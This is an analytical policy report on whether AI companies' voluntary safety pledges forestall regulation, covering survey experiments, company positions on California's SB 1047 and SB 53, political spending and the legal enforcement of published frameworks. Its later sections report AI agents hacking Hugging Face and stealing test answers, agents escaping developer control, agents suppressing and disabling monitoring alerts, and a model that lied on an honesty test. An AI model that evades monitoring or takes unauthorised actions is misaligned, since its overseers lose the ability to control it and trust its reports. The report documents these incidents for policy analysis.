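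Kim and colleagues then repeated the test in which a whole industry takes voluntary action and found no effect in the full sample. Among people who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than two points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

It isn't clear why the two teams got such different results. Kim and colleagues' replication is good evidence that the effect on the general public is smaller than Malhotra and colleagues found, but it provides little evidence about activists and officials, whom they didn't test. Officials matter a lot to the theory because companies usually make their case to them directly.

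The findings may differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring a practice that companies had already adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went much further, such as a ban on plastic containers when companies had promised more recycled content. A moderate programme is an alternative to a ban, but it can be an argument for a law requiring other companies to do the same.

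If this distinction carries over to AI, company pledges should do little to weaken support for laws requiring safety tests or published frameworks, and might strengthen it by showing that such measures are feasible. Pledges should do more to weaken support for drastic proposals, such as a ban on building more powerful systems. Companies that want to avoid a ban would therefore gain from making pledges, even if this made milder laws more likely.

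### What people want for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters without asking about it directly.

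Each person saw nine pairs of proposed AI regulations, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals had three features:

- the purpose was to protect people from harm or to promote innovation;
- government authorities or technology firms would write the rules;
- the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

A person might have had to choose between a national safety rule written by technology firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. If nobody cared who wrote the rules, people would choose proposals written by firms half the time, averaged over the proposals' other features.

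People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. They preferred government-written proposals to company-written ones by a smaller margin, roughly 51.5% to 48.5%. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. On workplace AI, people overall had no clear preference between the two.

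Only 61% of participants passed an attention check, which required them to follow an instruction hidden in a question about news sources. The results among those who passed were similar, and if anything slightly stronger.

The gap is much bigger in American polls that offer the choice directly. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Similarly, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Among voters aged 18 to 34, only 50% chose required review.

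The gap between 3 points and 43 comes mostly from method. In the conjoint experiment, people weighed authorship against two other features, one of which they cared about far more. A poll that offers only "required" or "voluntary" makes that feature the whole choice. Wording matters too, as support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions about federal oversight in the institute's poll. The poll drew its respondents from opt-in panels, so the results may represent voters less well than the stated 4.2-point margin of error implies.

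A poll later that month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), found that 89% of 1,690 adults would require companies to disclose safety-test results. Asked about regulations that the industry had proposed for itself, 43% thought companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves, 9% mainly to protect the public, and 15% to do both equally. The remaining third weren't sure. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a report on the same poll, found that support for required disclosure was nearly the same among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%).

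A company would struggle to win over such a sceptical public with a pledge. But people who are suspicious of companies' motives don't necessarily want laws. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relationship between people's trust in technology firms and their support for regulating AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the effect of trust in industry depended on whether the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was.

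None of these surveys tested whether telling people about a pledge changed their views. Someone who prefers required review to voluntary review in principle might still see a law as less urgent after hearing that every leading company already allows review.

The closest result comes from an AI Policy Institute poll on data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban it. When the alternative came with mandatory safeguards, 38% did. That 19-point drop is about as large as the one Malhotra and colleagues found among Audubon supporters, and it suggests that people treat moderate AI rules as a substitute for drastic ones. Because the safeguards were mandatory, the poll doesn't show whether a voluntary promise would have had the same effect.

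A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could describe the Seoul commitments to a random half of a survey sample, then ask everyone about two laws, one requiring the same things and one going much further. Verasight used the same method when it randomly told some respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, and left his name out for others. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it.

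With 1,690 people, such a test could detect a change of about five points or more, enough to find an effect as large as Malhotra and colleagues'. Reliably detecting a three-point change would take about 8,000 people. Some respondents should also learn how well companies had kept their promises, since the existing experiments mostly leave out broken promises.

### Positions on bills that required similar things

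The clearest evidence of whether a company wants a promise to stay voluntary is its response when a legislator proposes to make it compulsory. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

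Google, Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in Seoul that May, but by the end of August all three had opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the risks of frontier models and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

The Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds and judge whether it had met them, while SB 1047 would have let outsiders judge, with penalties. A company could sincerely intend to keep its promise and still not trust a state attorney general to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The companies' opposition to the bill shows that they valued the discretion a voluntary promise left them, but not that they made the promise in order to stop the bill.

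Other signatories took a different view. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after legislators made many of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had also signed at Seoul, said that California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto message he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. He didn't rely on the companies' voluntary promises, so the message gives no sign that those promises influenced him.

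OpenAI linked voluntary cooperation to relief from law much more directly the following year. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the federal government access to their models and knowledge in exchange for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. This would have been a form of *federal preemption*, in which a national rule overrides state laws, although the national arrangement would have been largely voluntary.

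This is the strongest documentary evidence that a leading developer has treated voluntary cooperation as something to trade for less regulation. The developer made the proposal openly, and there is a reasonable argument for it, since fifty sets of state rules could be expensive to follow and a federal agency has more technical expertise than most states. But only 16% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress acts and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

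OpenAI's position had also changed. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, was narrower. It focused on publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents, and left out the compulsory audits. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had joined the European Union's code of practice or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both. The proposal would have let a voluntary agreement replace a legal duty, although the EU code is also a way of complying with binding European law.

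Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it in September. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step. In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it while asking for a national standard.

The companies therefore resisted the bill that would have let outsiders overrule them, and were much more comfortable with laws that mostly required what they had already promised. Dana and Nadler's result would predict roughly this for the public, and it seems to apply to companies too. Once a developer has published a safety framework, a law requiring one adds little work for it and holds competitors without one to the same requirement.

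Companies may support binding rules because the rules would burden their rivals. Dana and Nadler cite a 2008 model by Denicolò in which a company voluntarily adopts strict measures to bring on tougher regulation and raise its rivals' costs. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, similarly accused Anthropic of using warnings about AI to capture regulators. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, is weak evidence for his theory because it applied mainly to large developers, most of which already had frameworks. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would probably have pushed for something more expensive. Anthropic may still have expected to benefit, and the public can gain from a rule whatever its supporters' motives.

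### Political spending

Spending money to elect a bill's supporters or opponents is stronger evidence of what a company or its leaders want than a letter supporting the bill, because it costs more. The commitments in the table were public by February 2026.

| Donors | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future | More than $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | Elect candidates who prefer light national rules to separate state laws |
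| Meta | Its own political committees, mostly for state elections | About $65 million | Elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Support candidates who favour AI safeguards |

Leading the Future's first named target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money, so his donation doesn't represent OpenAI's position. But his political aims are hard to separate entirely from the company's.

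These sums are large compared with what the industry spends jointly on safety. Anthropic's donation alone was larger than the Frontier Model Forum's $12 million research fund. The spending shows that those who want to influence AI laws don't rely on voluntary programmes to do it. If pledges were very effective at keeping laws away, there would be less need for a $100 million political fund. The comparison doesn't measure how much companies care about safety, because most of their safety spending is internal and unpublished.

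The two could still work together, because a candidate who opposes a bill may find it easier to defend that position by pointing to companies' promises. Kim and colleagues found that Coca-Cola's pledges didn't make the company more persuasive with the public, but didn't test whether pledges make companies more credible to regulators.

### Did promises follow the threat of law?

If companies make promises to forestall regulation, we would expect them to do so when a law looks likely and to let the expensive promises lapse when it doesn't.

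| Period | Threat of binding rules | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Rising: Congress was holding hearings and the EU was negotiating its AI Act | Seven signed the White House commitments |
| May 2024 | High: on 21 May, EU governments gave the AI Act final approval and California's Senate passed SB 1047 | Sixteen signed at Seoul on the same day |
| January to April 2025 | Falling in the US after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order | Several published their first safety frameworks; OpenAI added the clause letting it relax safeguards |
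| September 2025 to February 2026 | Mixed: California and New York enacted laws while Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment |
| June to November 2026 | Rising: the US government forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline, and senators held a hearing on rogue agents | Drafts for reporting incidents, plans for a standards body, and the Paris Call |

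The first half of the prediction fits well, but a pledge announced on almost any date would have fit it, because since 2023 there has nearly always been an AI bill before Congress, a state legislature or the European Parliament. Governments also drew up the White House and Seoul commitments and chose when to announce them, and South Korea and the UK didn't schedule their summit around a vote in the California legislature. A government that wants quick promises while it waits for a law would produce the same timing as companies trying to prevent one.

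In 2026 the agent break-ins came before both the new promises and much of the new political pressure. Companies that had suffered an embarrassing accident would have had reason to promise improvements even without pressure from legislators, as the theory of shared reputation predicts.

The second half of the prediction, that companies will retreat, is a better test because only some accounts expect it. The record is mixed. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published safety frameworks in February 2025, within weeks of Trump rescinding Biden's order. If they had promised frameworks only because of US regulation, that would have been a good time to drop them. However, they still faced the EU's AI Act and a deadline at the Paris summit that would have been embarrassing to miss.

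Both OpenAI's new clause that April and its request a month earlier for relief from state laws fit the prediction. But competition had also increased, and we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 only partly fits the idea that companies make voluntary commitments to forestall law. The federal government was hostile to new rules at the time, so Anthropic had less reason to forestall them, but 12 days earlier the company had announced a $20 million donation to a group campaigning for AI safeguards. A company that had made its promise to keep laws away would have little reason to fund a campaign for them around the time it dropped the promise.

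A better explanation may be that Anthropic had hoped its rivals would soon face the same limits and, when they didn't, was unwilling to bear the burden alone. Both this account and the forestalling account predict that a company will weaken its promises after the threat of law recedes. But a company should support a law that covers everyone if it wants its rivals bound, and oppose that law if it wants to avoid being bound itself.

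Positions on bills are therefore better evidence about motive than dates are. Anthropic's record since 2024 mostly fits the first pattern. OpenAI, Google and Meta fit the second on SB 1047, and OpenAI's 2025 submission fits it particularly well. They later accepted milder laws, perhaps because they had changed their minds or because they preferred a weak law to the risk of a strong one.

Even a company's positions on bills don't show why it signed a pledge years earlier. Safety staff may also have drafted a framework because they believed in it, while policy staff cited it to legislators because it was useful. Direct evidence would be an internal message from before the signing in which staff weighed the pledge against a pending bill. Lawsuits sometimes make such messages public, and Florida's case against OpenAI might do so.

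## What changed when published standards became legally binding

Senator Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so outsiders can compare how companies treat their promises before and after courts can penalise violations. The comparison is rough because companies also faced pressure from competition, European law and the agent break-ins in the same months.

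### What California made compulsory

Voluntary frameworks directly shaped the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Lawmakers wrote in the bill that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, and cited uneven reporting as a reason to make them compulsory.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its models internally. A court can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but only the state's attorney general can bring the case.

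The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company decides which test results would indicate such a risk and how it will respond.

| Subject | Voluntary version | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Promised at Seoul; eight of twenty signatories had not done so by December 2025 | Compulsory for large developers |
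| Following it | The company judges itself | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Stopping if risks stay too high | Promised at Seoul | No duty, unless the company's own framework contains one |
| Changing the framework | Explain publicly | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Reporting on a new model | Promised to the White House, with no deadline | Compulsory before or at release |
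| Outside testing | Promised to the White House | Disclose how far outsiders were involved; no duty to involve any |
| Internal use of models | Mostly left out | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | No deadline in the Paris Call | Report within 15 days, under a narrow definition |

Legislators therefore made the less demanding promises compulsory and left the most demanding one, to stop, up to the companies. They also dropped external verification. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied against it.

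The law did add one protection that most companies had not pledged. Developers may not use contracts to stop employees who work on serious risks from reporting concerns to the attorney general, and large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

### The European and New York versions

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet those rules. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show compliance, while those that don't must show compliance in another way. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

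The Code demands more than California does. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk, whereas a Californian framework only has to address the listed subjects. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse, while the Code requires extensive measures against it. Much of the detail in Europe's binding regime is therefore in the Code, which no company has to sign.

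They also doubt that the regime suits AI agents. The Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which may not hold for an agent that plans and adapts. It divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which could slow a response, and governments struggle to pay for the expertise they would need.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Illinois has passed a law on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

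| Law | Date of effect | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is about $1 million in California and $600 million in Europe. The threat of a fine should therefore change behaviour much more in Europe, provided companies believe that the AI Office will impose one. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had fined a model developer.

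### What companies did as the deadlines arrived

SB 53 could do little to get more frameworks published, since the leading American developers already had them. The eight Seoul signatories without a framework were mostly small developers or companies based outside the United States, and probably few, if any, meet both SB 53's revenue and computing thresholds. European law may have had more effect, since xAI finished its overdue framework in the month the EU's rules began to apply.

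Google's reports on new models allow a closer comparison. In March 2025, when only its promise to the White House applied, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety summary. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required a report by the time any new or "substantially modified" frontier model is released.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. Google told the group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher infers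 that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

If Gallagher is right, the delay shrank from three weeks to one after the law took effect, but Google's account implies that the company owed no new report. SB 53 doesn't settle the question, because it lets each developer describe in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to require a new report.

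Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework designed to satisfy the law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with defined levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If so, Anthropic's most detailed promises are in the voluntary policy, and breaking them would probably not bring a fine. Anthropic probably also didn't have to justify changes to that policy within 30 days.

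### Does liability make companies promise less?

Anthropic's two documents are the best evidence that companies write vaguer standards when those standards become legally binding. A court can more easily tell when a company has broken a precise promise, so a company that faces a penalty has a reason to write vaguely.

As an invented example, suppose that promising to follow a precise rule, such as halting training above a certain test score, earns a company $2 million a year through greater customer trust, and that the company has a 10% chance of breaking the rule each year. If a breach costs only a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000 a year and the company should make the promise. If a breach also leads to a public case that brings $50 million in legal costs and lost contracts, the expected cost rises to $5.1 million a year, and the company would do better to promise only "appropriate"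 action.

Liability doesn't explain everything companies withdrew, however. The progress of Anthropic's rivals, which the company cited, better explains why it deleted its pause commitment in February 2026. SB 53's fine gave it little reason to do so, because it had already kept the commitment out of the compliance document.

A voluntary promise with severe consequences can also distort a company's judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if the threat of having to pause tempts a company to misread its own tests, a fine would strengthen the temptation.

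When a company publishes fewer safety promises, outsiders may sometimes get a more accurate list of what it will do. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that no longer expects to keep a promise therefore has a legal reason to delete it.

Gallagher argues that outside audits won't be enough, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against a document it had designed to be easy to follow. He prefers the model of financial accounting, in which an independent body writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Policy writer Dean Ball argues that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for officials to fix good standards in law. The two positions are partly compatible, since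 specialists outside both government and the companies could write and update the standards. The EU's Code comes closer to this than California's law does, although Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry's role in setting European standards could weaken them.

### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes this as the company's first launch treated as "High" for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. That classification was supposed to bring safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53.

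OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that the model lacked this autonomy, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

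California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI, and no penalty had been made public by early December. A court might have found the case difficult because, according to Stelling and colleagues, it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. But the law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements and doesn't mention failures to follow a framework, so a sincere misreading of its framework might not have protected OpenAI.

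A similar dispute arose before the law took effect. xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

In both cases the company released the model and defended the release with its own interpretation of its own rule. The legal duty doesn't seem to have made OpenAI more cautious than xAI had been. But it gave critics an official to complain to, and it gave OpenAI a reason to state its interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

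### A break-in that the law did not cover

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 renewed questions about OpenAI's framework. Several experts thought the models involved had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, also pointed out that agents that had worked independently over a weekend clearly had long-range autonomy.

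OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models had reached the threshold. In September it described Astra as its first model to do so, which implies it thought the July models had not. Johnston conceded that the wording was open to dispute, because the threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the attack had used the most serious kind. Nolan's article calls the framework a voluntary commitment, but by then SB 53 had required OpenAI to comply with its published framework for almost seven months.

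According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not require the attack to be reported. Most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents that steal test answers from another company may not meet either condition. Wiener called the outcome a mistake.

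On 22 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by adding explicit duties to monitor models during training and testing and to maintain security measures throughout development, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. OpenAI was already tightening its own controls, so the new duties would have added little to its costs. On 18 November California published broader recommendations for legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

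### Published promises as evidence in court

State attorneys general used other powers while SB 53 went untested. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in what Reuters describes as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

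The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Prosecutors can use it to pursue breaches of other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

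The state uses OpenAI's published safety statements as evidence. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, that these assurances were misleading, and that the company broke its own internal policies. A safety promise can therefore have legal force even if no law required the company to make it. In signalling terms, this strengthens tied hands, because a company that gives a false assurance risks legal action as well as embarrassment.

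But California also uses OpenAI's admissions against it. The complaint cites the company's statement to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A competitor that had not looked for such incidents would have had fewer to admit. Companies filing reports under the SAFE draft would run the same risk of having their disclosures used against them.

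Withholding information also carries legal risk. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major developer had identified, and that it would continue to share information with the attorney general. The state's claims are still allegations.

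California wants a court order to make OpenAI test its models safely, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The total penalty depends on what a court would count as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. If each of a million people who relied on a misleading assurance counted separately, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The order could matter more than the money because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

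Another lawsuit uses companies' warnings as evidence. Days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private groups can't enforce SB 53's fines, so they sued under the older Unfair Competition Law. They quote Anthropic's statement to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. If the suit succeeds, companies may become less willing to describe their products' dangers, although investors' legal rights to accurate information would limit how much they could leave out.

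OpenAI's 2025 restructuring produced a narrower kind of binding promise. To get approval from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI signed an agreement that included security commitments and a committee to review the safety of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. The state could bargain for these terms because OpenAI needed its approval. The committee did not prevent the July attack, and OpenAI gave it oversight of the review that followed.

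### Government testing and the June 2026 order

The US government has mostly tested new models with their developers' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to major models before and after release. The institute could examine a model and suggest improvements, but it had no power under the agreements to block a release. After the break-ins of summer 2026, major AI companies signed another agreement, organised by the White House, to develop AI responsibly. That agreement is nonbinding (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

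The government acted much more forcefully in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take Mythos and Claude Fable 5 offline on the 12th. The government also issued a separate executive order on pre-release testing that month.

Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024 and had voluntarily held Mythos back in April, but it still received the order. This gives companies little reason to expect that voluntary cooperation will protect them from compulsion. However, the order covered only one company's models, and outsiders cannot tell whether keeping Mythos offline for 18 days prevented any harm.

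| | Promise | Published duty | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Seoul commitments; 2024 testing agreements | SB 53 | Commerce Department, June 2026 |
| Visible change | Nine companies published their first frameworks; government testers got early access | Anthropic wrote a compliance document; developers must justify changes to their frameworks and report internal risks to the state | Anthropic withdrew two models |
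| Changed a release decision? | Occasionally, when a company applied its own threshold | No public case | Yes, at once |
| Who judges compliance? | The company | The company first, then the attorney general and a court | The government |
| Main weakness | The company can withdraw it | The company writes the rule it must follow | It covers only the models named |

Binding standards can also change conduct that outsiders never see. Reports of incidents and internal risks under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so a developer could have filed several in 2026 without the public knowing. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports each year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.
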